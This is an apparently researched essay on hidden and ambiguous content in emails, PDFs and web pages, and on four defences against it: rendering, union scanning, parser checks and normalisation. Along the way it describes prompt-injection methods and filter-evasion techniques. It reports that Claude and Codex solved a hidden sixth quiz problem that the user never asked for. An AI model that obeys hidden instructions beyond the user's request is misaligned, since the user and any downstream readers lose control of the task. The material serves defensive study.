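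The font trick still works on AI tools. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested six platforms and found that it misled most of those that relied on PDF text extraction, while the OCR-based ones were robust. They recommend drawing the page and using computer vision when security matters. Tritium's *Noroboto* reports a May 2026 test using a contract that displayed Maryland as the governing law. Every AI platform tested answered Delaware when given the contract as a Word file.

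Liu and Ming also consider reading the drawn page the strongest defence against such documents, if the service does it every time. They tested Google's Gemini 3 on 25 ways of making a PDF's extracted text differ from its display. Through Google's developer interface, 12 affected its answers. In the web chat, none did when the file had one, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 did when it had 120 pages and the altered page was at the end. This suggests that the web chat read short files as images but switched to text extraction for long ones, probably to save money. The web chat didn't tell the user about the switch, so a company that had tested it only on short files would have overestimated its protection.

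### The sixth algebra problem

Hidden text can also change an assistant's task without looking malicious. In Howard's quiz, for example, two assistants solved a problem that wasn't on the printed page. Howard made two PDFs that looked the same when printed, each with five problems and an optional challenge. Claude and Codex received one version or the other in fresh sessions, with the same request for a complete answer sheet and no warning about hidden text.

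The altered file's hidden text contained instructions to solve a sixth problem, a simple quadratic equation. It also contained instructions to identify the assistant's provider and version, deal with a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*. Both assistants solved the sixth problem, but neither visibly followed the other instructions. Neither added a problem when given the unaltered file. Claude explained that it had included the sixth problem for completeness, although it wasn't on the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as document content, not as instructions, but then solved the problem.

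A filter looking for suspicious language in the model input would probably have caught the request about the signature, but it would have had no reason to flag a quadratic equation in an algebra quiz. Howard objects that whoever hid the equation there had no authority to add it. The user had asked for an answer sheet for the quiz, the page that students would see had five problems, and the user had not agreed to a longer assignment. A model that received only the drawn page would have kept to the user's assignment.

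One could reply that the request asked for a "complete" answer sheet and that both assistants disclosed the extra problem. The disclosure makes the mistake easy to correct here, but it would be less useful if the hidden text added a sixth item to a purchase order and an agent placed the order before anyone read its notes.

### Text for people who don't see the page

A blind person using a screen reader may hear a description of a chart, or a label for a button that shows only an icon. If an application removed everything outside the rendered view, an assistant helping that person would lose those descriptions and labels.

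Google's search policy explicitly allows text for screen readers, according to Pepper's *Hidden content SEO in 2026*. The website checker squirrelscan also exempts this text, along with collapsed menus and closed dialogs, according to its documentation page *Hidden text and links*. Text in layouts for different devices needs a similar exemption. Talos points out that some legitimate emails contain several layouts and show the one that fits the screen. A filter that renders such an email only at desktop width would wrongly ignore the text that a phone displays.

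A defender of the position can answer by counting as content anything that a person would receive in normal use, whether on a screen, through a screen reader or by opening a menu. For example, one of the hidden instructions on Saxton's test page was in a one-pixel element that screen readers were told to skip. It reached the model, but this wider rule would exclude it because no visitor would see or hear it.

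However, the wider rule would let through the instruction that Saxton put in an image's alternative text, because a screen reader would read it aloud, even though sighted users would see only the image. Attackers could then move their instructions into accessibility text, so the filter would have to check that text too. The application could pass the text to the model labelled with the image or button it describes. This keeps the descriptions but gives up the simple rule that the content is whatever appears on the screen.

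### When the model reads something else

A filter that checks only the page as displayed can do harm if the model receives extracted text, because hidden text then reaches the model unchecked. In Gibney's test, such a filter would have missed the hidden text that altered the summaries. *CrackedPDFs* points out that a detector that relies only on OCR may likewise miss hidden content in a PDF.

A company could create this problem by following sensible advice about spam. Talos recommends removing hidden text before detection, which keeps newsletter padding from affecting the filter and worked well enough when only people read the mail. But if the company's gateway then delivers the original HTML, and an assistant reads text extracted from it, that text still contains the hidden instructions.

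The remedy is to apply the rule to the model as well, by giving it an image of the rendered page or text that OCR reads from that image. This takes more processing than ordinary extraction, and it has to be done for every route by which content reaches the model. OCR also makes mistakes. The PDF Association warns that it can miss very small or pale type, so a contract's small print might be left out of the model's input even though a careful person could read it.

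### Instructions in plain view

Software can also draw text that almost nobody will see. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe phishing emails, flagged by Sublime's filter, that contained a passage in small grey type aimed at AI security scanners. The passage sat far below the message, after a long blank space. A rule that counted everything on the drawn page would include it, though few recipients would scroll down that far. Google's test of whether visitors can "easily" view the text works better here, but someone must decide how small, pale or far down the page text can be before it stops counting.

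Other instructions are visible. Saxton's page included an open note to AI assistants, and Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, showed that an innocent-looking image in an advertising slot can steer an agent that works from screenshots. Treating the rendered view as the content doesn't stop either attack. A defender can reply that the rule determines what counts as the page's content, and that the application still has to limit what a page can make an agent do.

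Keeping instructions visible gives people a chance to notice them, at least when they are written in words. This helps much less when an agent processes invoices overnight, because nobody is looking at the rendered view. That view still matters the next morning, when the company opens the invoice to find out why the agent paid it.

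## Third position: check every version and act on disagreement

The first position can leave the clerk unprotected, and the second can do the same to an assistant that reads hidden text. Under the third position, the filter extracts and checks every version that some reader could plausibly get, instead of relying on one authoritative version. It holds the item if any version is harmful or if the versions conflict.

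Checking everything that any of several extraction methods yields is *union scanning*. Write $P$ for the set of methods and $E_p(D)$ for the content that method $p$ recovers from item $D$. The filter checks

$$F(D) = \bigcup_{p \in P} E_p(D).$$

Coverage then holds for every reader whose software recovers only content that at least one of these methods also recovers.

The argument for union scanning is that one item can have several legitimate readers. Suppose two employees open the same email in different mail programs, and only one of the programs shows an attachment. A filter that perfectly imitates the other program will miss the attachment. Checking only one version is unsafe here because the two employees see different versions.

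### Filters and mail programs that disagree

Email filtering has had this problem for decades. In June 2002, Skoll warned in *MIME::Tools Perl module and virus scanners* that there were probably many ways to evade scanners on mail servers, whatever software they used to parse messages. In May 2016, the security company Certego (2016) began to detect spam campaigns that used one of these ways, placing malicious attachments in a part of the message that content filters overlooked. A few of the most common mail programs and webmail services still extracted the attachments.

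The method is still in use. IRONSCALES's *The Attachment Inside the Attachment* describes a phishing email from April 2026 that carried its payload in a second email attached to the first. Forwarded messages and bounce notices have the same structure, so a filter can't reject every email that has another attached, but IRONSCALES says many gateways don't fully examine the inner message. The company sells email security, so it has an interest in describing other products as weak.

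Mail systems can even disagree about who sent a message. *Composition Kills* identified 18 attacks that exploit inconsistencies between the components that verify a sender's identity and those that display it. In one example, Gmail verified a message as coming from facebook.com using a key it had fetched from the researchers' server.

The most systematic search for gaps in attachment scanning is *Inbox Invasion*, a 2025 Black Hat Asia talk on research that Zhang, Chen and colleagues published in 2024 at CCS, an academic security conference. They developed a testing method called MIMEminer and applied it to 16 content detectors, including those of Gmail and iCloud, and seven mail programs, including Outlook and Thunderbird. They found 19 new ways to get an attachment past a detector, which they sorted into three main categories. All the services and mail programs they tested were affected,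 though not necessarily by every method.

Google, Apple, Tencent and the Chinese mail provider Coremail acknowledged the reports, as did the maintainers of two open-source projects, Amavis and MIME-tools. Amavis passes mail to virus and spam scanners and relies on MIME-tools to parse messages. According to Debian's *CVE-2024-28054*, if a message defined the boundary between its parts more than once, Amavis could divide it differently from the recipient's mail program and so check the wrong content for malware. NVD's *CVE-2024-28054* (2024), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as "Interpretation Conflict".

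Both projects treat the ambiguity itself as a reason to act, instead of choosing a correct interpretation. In *SECURITY*, Skoll (2024) announced a MIME-tools function that reports whether a message repeats certain headers or parameters, and advised administrators to quarantine or reject any message that does. Amavis added a category for messages with ambiguous boundaries, which it labels "unchecked". Its release notes, reproduced in *mail-filter/amavisd-new* (Britov, 2024), encourage administrators to disarm or quarantine such messages.

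### Comparing four parsers automatically

In *Email Smuggling with Differential Fuzzing of MIME Parsers* (2025), Andarzian, Meyers and Poll compared four open-source programs that parse email: the mail server Postfix, the spam filter SpamAssassin, the virus scanner ClamAV and the mail program Evolution. They used *differential fuzzing*, which means generating many odd inputs, giving each to several programs and looking for different outputs. They took Evolution's output as the reference and ignored trivial differences such as line endings.

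They generated the messages with two tools. AFL++ records which parts of a program's code each input reaches and uses this to choose the next inputs. It produced 448 messages that at least one of the other programs parsed differently from Evolution. T-Reqs builds messages from a description of the MIME format. It produced many thousands of such messages, which the researchers cut to 349 by removing those that followed the same path through the code as another message.

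These are counts of test messages, and many messages can share one cause. After inspecting roughly half of the larger groups by hand, Andarzian and colleagues identified 15 root causes. Most involved malformed or repeated headers. For example, when a message declared two conflicting content types, Evolution used the first, while SpamAssassin and ClamAV used the second. The rest involved decoding, where programs differed in how much damage they tolerated.

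A parser disagreement does not always let a message past a filter. The researchers sent messages through a complete system of Postfix, SpamAssassin, ClamAV and two mail programs, using harmless test strings that the filters are designed to catch. Three of the 15 causes of disagreement let a message past SpamAssassin, one of them only if the recipient used Evolution. None let a message past ClamAV, but the researchers couldn't test three of the causes with these strings. They suggest that other parts of the system may alter the message on the way, or that the filters may also inspect the raw data before parsing it.

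The second mail program, Thunderbird, had not been part of the fuzzing. It differed from Evolution on at least four of the causes. Andarzian and colleagues point out that a sender could use this to show different content to different users. This is the situation of the two employees, and it occurred with two widely available programs.

### Chen's procedure

Chen, one of the researchers behind *Inbox Invasion*, turned this idea into a procedure in the Internet-Draft of March 2026. It sets out what a receiving mail server should do before it delivers a message:

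1. The server validates the message's structure. It looks for faults that parsers are known to handle differently, such as conflicting headers, missing boundaries and damaged encodings.
2. It parses the message strictly, following the MIME standards. If the standards require a decoder to skip stray characters and continue, the server must do so, because stopping early would leave it with less content than a correct mail program would show.
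3. It parses the message again in a "compatible" way, which imitates the mistakes that real mail programs tolerate.
4. It combines all the attachments that either parse found.
5. It scans every one of them with the same malware, policy and archive checks that an ordinary attachment would get.
6. It decides what to do with the message. If one attachment is malicious, the verdict normally applies to the whole message.
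7. It can record the result in a header for other systems in the same organisation.

In the first step, the server classifies each fault as fatal or ambiguous. A *fatal* fault means the message can't be trusted to have a single safe interpretation, so the server must reject or quarantine it. By default, fatal faults include an empty boundary, a null character in a relevant header, and headers that directly contradict each other about the message's structure. A message with an *ambiguous* fault may still be usable, so it continues to the later steps.

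Suppose the strict parse finds one attachment, the compatible parse finds two, and both attachments pass the malware scan. Under the sixth step, Chen's default is still to quarantine the message or otherwise restrict it, because the two parses disagreed. An organisation may choose to deliver it, but must do so deliberately.

The procedure is meant to ensure coverage, which means that what the server scans "must not be narrower than the client-side exposure view", in Chen's words. A server that can't meet this condition with enough confidence must reject, quarantine or clean the message.

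An AI assistant's software could use the header in the last step to identify ambiguous messages without parsing the originals. But anyone can add such a header to an email before sending it, so Chen requires systems to ignore every copy that their own organisation's servers didn't add.

Chen recommends introducing the checks in stages. The server first only logs faults, then reports them internally, then quarantines messages with fatal faults or conflicting parses. It rejects messages outright only for faults that have proved reliable signs of trouble. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023), which describes a detector for email fraud, reports that "nearly any kind of malformed header or HTML" turns up in real traffic. So an organisation that began with quarantine could lose a lot of legitimate mail before it discovered which of its suppliers use bad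 software.

The draft's requirements carry less authority than their capitalized "MUST" suggests. The draft was an individual submission by one researcher, and Chen's source file labels it informational and without consensus. It also reports no trial of the procedure, so the evidence that the problem exists is much stronger than the evidence that this solution works.

### Comparing the plain text with the HTML

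Chen's procedure compares attachments, but the invoice's two bank accounts are in the text of the message. A strict parser and a compatible one would find the same two text parts, so a filter would have to compare what the parts mean to detect the conflict.

SpamAssassin has a rule, MPART_ALT_DIFF, that makes a crude comparison of this kind. It converts the HTML part to text, splits both parts into words, and counts the distinct words in the HTML part. It then removes each word that occurs at least as often in the plain part. If the HTML part has $h$ distinct words and $u$ of them remain, the difference is

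$$100 \times \frac{u}{h}\ \text{per cent}.$$

The rule applies only when almost all the words in the HTML part are missing from the plain-text part. Even then, it adds points to the message's spam score and doesn't block the message by itself.

This weak response makes sense because the two parts of a harmless email often differ completely. A newsletter's plain part may be one line inviting the reader to open the web version, which would give a difference close to 100%. The fraudulent invoice would differ by only 10% if its HTML part had 120 distinct words and the plain part lacked only the fraudster's account number and 11 words from the hidden request. If there were no hidden request and only the account number was missing, the difference would be less than 1%.

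The size of a difference is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A filter for invoices would do better to extract the account number, amount, due date and payee from each part and compare those. It would then ignore the newsletter, which contains no payment details, and catch the invoice even if only one number had changed.

### Comparing a document with its drawn page

*PhantomLint* applies the comparison to PDFs and web pages. The tool divides a document's text into blocks and searches each one for phrases that resemble instructions to an AI, such as a request for a positive review. If it finds one, it renders that part of the page as an image and runs OCR on it. It reports a hidden prompt only if words from the suspicious phrase are missing from the OCR result.

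OCR can sometimes read text that a person can't see, such as almost-white letters on a white background, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas before it runs OCR. The tool searches for suspicious phrases first because OCR is slow, and because the search limits the comparison to passages where a difference would matter.

*PhantomLint* reports results for 3,402 documents in four groups:

| Documents | Number | Result |
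|---|---|---|
| Made for the test, with prompts hidden in various ways | 26 | All found |
| Real documents with a hidden prompt, mostly CVs and academic preprints | 113 | All found, at least in part |
| Real documents with a visible prompt | 6 | No alarms |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference | 3,257 | Three false alarms |

The six documents with visible prompts show why comparing versions helps, since a filter that searched only for suspicious phrases would probably have flagged an article that quotes a prompt injection to discuss it. All three false alarms came from OCR errors, two on short runs of non-English letters and one on very small print.

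The perfect detection rate shows that the tool can tell whether a familiar prompt is hidden, whatever the hiding method, but not how often it would find a prompt in new wording. Most of the real documents came from web searches for well-known injection phrases, and several of those phrases are almost identical to entries on the tool's own list of ten. A hidden statement that a vendor holds a security certificate, as in Li's compliance report, doesn't resemble an instruction, so the tool would probably never compare that passage with the page.

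The comparison finds words in the text that the page doesn't show, but not words on the page that are missing from the text. It also ignores word order, so the scrambled text in Liu and Ming's grid would pass, because both versions contain the same words. The SpamAssassin rule has the same two weaknesses.

### The invoice, checked three ways

A filter that applied union scanning to the fraudulent invoice would check at least three versions of the message separately. The company's records list the supplier's account as 4417.

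| Version | Bank account | Hidden request | Result of checking this version alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text part | 4417 | Absent | Pass |
| Visible text of the HTML part | 9062 | Absent | Hold: account not in the records |
| All text in the HTML part | 9062 | Present | Hold: account not in the records, and instructions to an AI |

The filter holds the message because two of the three versions fail. That decision doesn't depend on whether the clerk uses a text-only mail program or which part the assistant reads.

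Now suppose the invoice comes from a new supplier, so the company has no account on file. A filter that checks only the plain part or only the visible HTML has no reason to flag the account number. But the two versions give different account numbers, and an honest supplier has no reason to send that. The filter can hold the message for that mismatch alone, and someone can phone the supplier to ask which account is right.

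The fraudster can avoid this by putting 9062 in both parts and leaving out the hidden request. The versions of the false invoice then agree, so only the supplier records or the phone call can reveal the fraud.

Union scanning also has to deal with padding, since it makes the filter read text that no person sees. The solution is to score each version separately and keep the worst score:

$$s(D) = \max_{p \in P}\, s\big(E_p(D)\big),$$

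where a higher score means more suspicious. In the earlier example, where hidden words cut an email's score from 10% to 1%, the padded version still gets 1%, but the visible version gets 10%, and the filter uses the 10%. If the filter put all the text into one pile, the padding would work again.

Keeping the worst score has a price, because one bad version is enough to stop a message whose visible text is fine.

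### Cost

Checking several versions takes more work than checking one. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds for each ICML paper and 44 seconds for each of the real documents with prompts, on a 2021 laptop. At 68 seconds each, 10,000 papers a day would require eight such laptops running around the clock, which a large company could afford. The delay is a bigger problem for a person waiting for an assistant to answer a question about a document.

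A browser can make a similar comparison much faster, because it has already worked out how to display the text. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a browser extension that reads these display settings and blocks text that is nearly transparent, has almost no size or is outside the page. The check takes about 0.02 milliseconds, which is roughly 17,000 times faster than sending the text to a cloud model.

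The extension is fast, but it looks only for particular hiding methods, and the prototype doesn't calculate colour contrast, so white text on a white background would get through. It also can't judge what visible text means. In a test with 1,000 attacks, local checks alone missed 86.9% of the attacks that relied on meaning. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded when a cloud model also judged the remaining text and a final check was applied to the agent's actions. Lan and Kaul recommend this order, with the quick comparison first and the more resource-intensive analysis only for what remains.

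Running more parsers also exposes more software to hostile input. Each parser may contain memory corruption bugs, which can let a malicious file crash a program or take control of it. Andarzian and colleagues found many of these bugs in Postfix, ClamAV and Evolution, though they weren't looking for them. The usual precaution is to run each parser in isolation, without access to the network or to other people's mail, so that an attacker who takes over one parser gains little.

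### Messages built to exhaust the filter

An attacker could try to overload the filter with messages that have a huge number of possible readings. If a message contains $k$ ambiguous points, and each can be read in two ways independently of the others, the message has $2^k$ readings, which is more than a million when $k = 20$.

The filter has to check only the readings that actual software produces, and five mail programs produce at most five. This is one practical advantage of Chen's rule that the compatible parse must not produce interpretations that no realistic mail program would.

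Chen also requires fixed limits on a message's size, the number of objects in it, how deeply its parts and archives are nested, how much data decoding may produce, and how long processing may take. The server must quarantine or reject any message that exceeds a limit. If it delivered such messages unscanned, an attacker could get past the filter by making a message too complicated to finish scanning.

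Quarantine protects the recipients but makes more work for the people who review the held mail. An attacker who sends thousands of overcomplicated messages can fill the queue so that reviewers miss a supplier's legitimate invoice. Rejecting messages with the worst faults while the sender's server is still connected shortens the queue and lets honest senders know that their message didn't arrive.

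### A reader missing from the list

Union scanning covers only the readers that its designer thought of, and the list of known faults is limited in the same way. When Skoll added the ambiguity check to MIME-tools in January 2024, it did not cover empty boundaries. Skoll says a later release added that case after a user pointed it out.

A filter can also miss a possible reading of a file before any parser runs, if it misidentifies the file type. Gmail uses Magika to identify each attachment's type and route it to the matching malware detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) showed that changing a handful of bytes could make Magika send common types, such as Word documents and PDFs, to the wrong detectors. It also confirmed, in work with researchers at Gmail, that malware altered this way could evade the entire pipeline. If the file type is uncertain,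 union scanning would mean running the detectors for every type the recipient's software might recognise.

Holding a message that two known parsers interpret differently gives some protection to people whose software isn't on the list, because such a message is likely to cause problems for a third parser too. But a new program may still read a message differently when two known parsers agree on it, since they may agree only because they share a library or a convention.

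Chen proposes keeping a collection of malformed messages and running it regularly through the filter and every mail program the organisation supports. If a program displays something that the filter didn't extract, the administrators add a parser for it or start quarantining messages with that fault. The same collection can test an AI assistant, provided its developer can see what text the assistant's software extracts. These tests don't protect an employee who forwards an email to an assistant the company has never tested, and the filter's log will show only that the versions it checked agreed.

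## Fourth position: rewrite the item into one form before anyone reads it

The fourth position is *normalisation*. A program rewrites each incoming item into one simple, unambiguous form, the filter checks that form, and staff and their assistants receive only that form. Because the delivered version has only one reading, the company doesn't need to predict every reading of the original, as union scanning tries to do.

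Write $N(D)$ for the rewritten item. The filter and every reader must receive exactly $N(D)$, down to the last byte. This is the *same-bytes condition*. Those bytes must also give all of them the same content:

$$R_r\big(N(D)\big) = F\big(N(D)\big) \quad \text{for every reader } r.$$

The same-bytes condition isn't enough alone, because two mail programs can find different attachments in identical bytes, so the new form must also be simple. A few paragraphs of plain text have no fonts, styles or nested parts for programs to interpret differently, so even an assistant the company has never tested will almost certainly recover the same words.

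If both conditions hold, the filter checks everything that anyone reads and nothing more. A mail gateway can do this without knowing which assistant will open the message, but a filter that checks the model input needs access to the finished text.

### Rewriting network traffic

In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham described how a monitor and the machine it protects can reconstruct the same packets differently. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich proposed a solution in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001). Their *traffic normaliser* sits in the path of traffic into a site and rewrites ambiguous packets before either the monitor or the receiving machine gets them.

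In their example, an attacker sends two different letters for each of four positions in a message: n or r, then o or i, then c or o, then t or e. The receiving machine could end up with any of 16 texts, including "root" and "nice". Checking all 16 would be the network version of union scanning, and the number of texts would likewise double with each ambiguous position. The normaliser keeps the first letter to arrive for each position and overwrites the later one, so the monitor and the receiving machine both get "noct".

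That may not be what the receiving machine would have read without the normaliser. Handley and colleagues accept this because a connection that carries contradictory copies of the same data has already gone wrong. The monitor no longer has to predict which copy the receiving machine will use.

They worked through the protocols' headers field by field and found more than 70 possible repairs. In a test that copied packets within a computer's memory, their program handled 100,000 packets a second, which they thought would be fast enough for a 100-megabit connection.

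A normaliser also has an advantage when an attacker tries to overwhelm it. When a monitor that only watches copies of the traffic runs out of memory, it misses attacks and the traffic still gets through. A normaliser can block whatever it has no room to process, although the attacker may then try to make it cut off legitimate connections.

### Rebuilding files

Security companies sell a similar process for files under the name *content disarm and reconstruction*. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) connects its product to British government advice on moving data between networks with different levels of trust. The advice was to transform complex data into simple types that a program can verify. The full process has five steps:

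1. The rewriter parses the original file and recovers its content. It treats any file embedded in the original the same way.
2. It keeps only the kinds of content on an allowed list, such as paragraphs and pictures. It drops everything else, including anything it doesn't recognise.
3. It writes a new file. For a PDF, Everfox's software extracts a description of the original, discards the original and builds a new PDF from the description.
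4. A separate program checks that the new file obeys the rules of the simple format, and the filter checks its content.
5. The system delivers only the new file.

Writing a new file is safer than deleting suspicious parts from the old one, because deletion leaves in any part that the rewriter didn't understand. DARPA's *Safe Documents*, which describes a US defence research programme, explains that attackers get past filters by exploiting gaps in what the filters know about a format. If the rewriter copies only content on an allowed list, a gap usually means that the reader loses some content, not that an attack gets through.

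File rebuilding mainly targets malware. GCSB's *Data Import and Export*, part of New Zealand's government security manual, notes that converting data to another format "can effectively destroy most malicious active content". A prompt injection consists of ordinary words rather than active content, so software that faithfully copies a PDF's text could also copy a white sentence on a white background. The new PDF would still store drawing instructions and text data separately, as any PDF does, so it could be free of malware and still give a person and an assistant different content.

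The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is changing its advice. It published a pattern for safely importing data, which vendors summarise as "transform and verify". Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that NCSC is retiring its original import and export patterns and will replace them over time. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) now describes how to manage risk across a whole data flow, and rejects the idea that a single appliance can eliminate it. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* says template patterns for secure data transfer are still to come.

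### Rewriting for a language model

Developers of AI systems use several kinds of rewrite, which leave different gaps.

| Rewrite | What it removes | What can still differ between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden elements | Text that styling hides, and some attributes | Text hidden by a method the program doesn't know |
| Normalising Unicode | Zero-width characters and variant forms of letters | Lookalike letters from other alphabets |
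| Converting to Markdown | Most styling and scripts | Link addresses and comments |
| Converting to plain text | All styling and markup | Very little, if people read the plain text too |
| Redrawing as an image | Text that isn't drawn on the page | The picture, if a later program resizes it |

NFKC, the usual rule for Unicode, replaces a full-width A with an ordinary one. But it doesn't change the Cyrillic а, which looks the same as the Latin a, so a rewriter also needs a list of lookalikes.

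A clerk and an AI assistant can receive the same bytes of a Markdown file and still read different text. The clerk's screen shows a link's label without its address and leaves out HTML comments, while the assistant reads the raw characters, including the address and the comments. To prevent this difference, the rewriter has to delete comments and print addresses in full.

### A test on 6,200 pages

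Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how well two of these rewrites protect a system that uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, which searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the user's question. The collection had 6,200 social-media-style pages, with instructions for the model in one of five places. The instruction was visible on about half the pages and hidden on the rest.

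One rewrite removed hidden elements and risky attributes but kept visible text. The other applied NFKC Unicode normalisation and deleted control characters. Besides these rewrites, Guo and Wei tested a citation rule. The model had to cite a retrieved passage in every sentence, and the system regenerated any sentence without a citation. Even with no defences, the prompt included an instruction not to follow instructions in retrieved text.

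The table gives the share of questions for which the model followed the planted instruction.

| Place of the instruction | No defence | Hidden elements removed | Unicode normalised | Both rewrites and citation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
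| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each rewrite worked on the tricks it was built for and did almost nothing about the others. Neither had much effect on accessibility labels. The 4.7% in the last column makes rewriting look more effective than it was, because the citation rule contributed to that result. Averaging the better of the two rewrites' results in each row gives about 10%, a rough estimate of what rewriting would achieve without the rule.

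The two rewrites did little harm to the search. Guo and Wei scored each search as $1/k$, where $k$ is the position of the first relevant page among the top ten results, and averaged the scores. The average fell from 0.462 to 0.450, and the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Removing hidden elements added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about a second.

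Guo and Wei then repeated the test on 2,350 real blog, documentation and forum pages, and adapted the instructions to get past the defences. The attack rate rose from 12.0% to 15.8% when the defence was removing hidden elements, and from 4.3% to 5.4% when every defence was on. They tested open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are well behind the current best, so the ranking of the defences is more likely to carry over to other systems than the exact rates are.

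### Signatures and traceroute

A digital signature covers exact bytes. If a rewriter changes the format of a signed contract, the signature no longer matches, even if every word is the same. The system can verify the signature on the original and pass the result to the clerk in a separate field. The clerk then has to trust the company's check, since nobody can repeat it without the original.

Handley and colleagues had the same problem with traffic that was unusual but legal. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many machines may pass it on. If the counter is low, the monitor can't determine whether the packet will reach its destination. The normaliser can remove this uncertainty by raising the counter, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring along the way. Handley and colleagues thought people often undervalue such features and give them up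 for short-term convenience. They left each site to decide which repairs it could accept.

The company faces the same choice with documents. A table converted to plain text may no longer show which price belongs to which item, and the company has to decide whether its staff can work without that information.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

A rewriter can also change what an item means. NFKC replaces a raised 2 with an ordinary one, so "10²" becomes "102". It also splits ½ into separate characters, so a late fee of "1½%" becomes "11⁄2%". Both changes follow from the Unicode standard, and a bug in the rewriter could cause worse ones.

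The filter, the clerk and the assistant would all receive the same wrong fee, so comparing what they read wouldn't reveal the error. Union scanning is more likely to reveal it, since a second method that leaves the ½ alone would produce a different figure.

A sender who knows the rewriting rule can also plan for it. In the "noct" example, the normaliser keeps the first letter, so an attacker who knows this can send the harmful word first. The normaliser ensures only that the monitor will then see that word. The filter also has to run after the rewrite, because joining fragments can create a harmful word, as it did with "unauthorized".

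The rewriter can also be attacked, because it has to parse every hostile file that arrives. Handley and colleagues expected attackers to overload their normaliser, or make it restart so that it lost track of open connections. If an email rewriter crashes or is overloaded, the safe response is to hold the message, as Chen requires when a message exceeds a scanning limit.

### The original by another route

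An assistant may still get the original. If the gateway rewrites an email but the mail server keeps the original for the company's records, an assistant with access to the mailbox could fetch the original HTML and read everything the rewriter removed. It could also follow a link in the rewritten email to a web page that nobody has rewritten.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, requires that gateways between networks with different levels of trust be designed so that nothing can bypass their security components. For an assistant, this means it can read only rewritten items, and every page and attachment it opens must first pass through the same rewriter. The original can stay in an archive that the assistant has no permission to read.

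According to *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure for the file-security company Glasswall, government departments wrap complex files in a safer format for transfer and unwrap them behind the gateway. This restores the original file, so someone still has to check it and remove any active code. Glasswall sells an alternative, but the logic is sound because a rewrite that the recipient reverses protects only during transfer.

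People can also break the same-bytes condition. If the clerk finds the rewritten invoice ugly and opens the original, the clerk and the assistant are again reading different documents.

### Text that strangers wrote

Rewriting gives every reader the same text, but that text may still contain hostile instructions. After Guo and Wei applied their defences, 49% of the remaining failures came from visible instructions in the body of a page. A rewriter that preserves visible text will preserve those instructions too.

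Two designs from July 2026 deal with this by sorting a web page's content according to who wrote it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) hides every part of the page that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews, comments and advertisements. The agent sees a placeholder, perhaps labelled "user comment", instead of the text.

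If the task depends on a comment, the agent can ask a second model that reads the hidden text. The second model must answer with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. It can't reply with a sentence, so it can't pass on a comment that tells the agent to log in at another address.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this with three agents on 100 tasks across ten websites that they built. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the strengthened attacks from an existing benchmark succeeded. This mostly confirms that the software works as designed, since the agent never reads the attacker's words.

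The restriction on answers makes some tasks impossible. On GitLab, a site where programmers collaborate, an agent couldn't report which new feature a user had requested, because the answer is a phrase. Nikolić and colleagues let the second model return text in such cases if the user approved it first. An answer of the right type can also be false. For example, an attacker could make the second model pick the wrong item from a list, and the agent would act on that item.

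Masking also depends on an honest site owner and correct labels. Nikolić and colleagues labelled three sites by hand and found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough. They also had a model infer the labels from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that it couldn't mislead the model. By their counts, the model missed about 7% of the groups of untrusted elements on Booking.com, about 10% on GitLab and none on Reddit.

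*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works without the site owner's help. It sorts content into four origins: the site's developers, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external sources such as advertisers. A model labels the page from the top of its element tree down, using only the current element and those above it. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it can label everything underneath as user content without reading any of it. No element can get a more trusted label than the element that contains it.

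Prismata then deletes whatever the task doesn't need. If the task needs the reviews, the agent may read them but can't click anything inside them. A separate check disables buttons unrelated to the task, so an agent ordering a bow tie can't reset the customer's password.

In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%. The agent used the small model GPT-5.4 mini and failed most tasks even without the defence, so the reduction might be larger or smaller for a more capable agent.

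Prismata lets the agent read some untrusted text, which makes it more flexible than masking but gives a dishonest review a chance to influence a purchase. It filters only text, so an agent that also took a screenshot of the original page would see the pop-up that Prismata had deleted.

Emails have less of a mix of trusted and outside text. Everything in the fraudulent invoice comes from the sender, so a system that masked outsiders' text would hide the whole message. The assistant could still query the second model for the account number and receive 9062, which is a valid number.

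### The invoice, rewritten

The company now has to decide what its rewriter should keep from the invoice.

| Rewriting rule | Account in the new version | Hidden request |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plain-text part | 4417 | Absent |
| Keep the visible text of the HTML part | 9062 | Absent |
| Keep all text in the HTML part | 9062 | Present, and visible to the clerk |
| Keep both parts, without hidden text | 4417 and 9062 | Absent |

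Every rule gives the filter, the clerk and the assistant the same invoice. Because the third rule removes the styling, it also lets the clerk read the request that the fraudster meant only for an AI.

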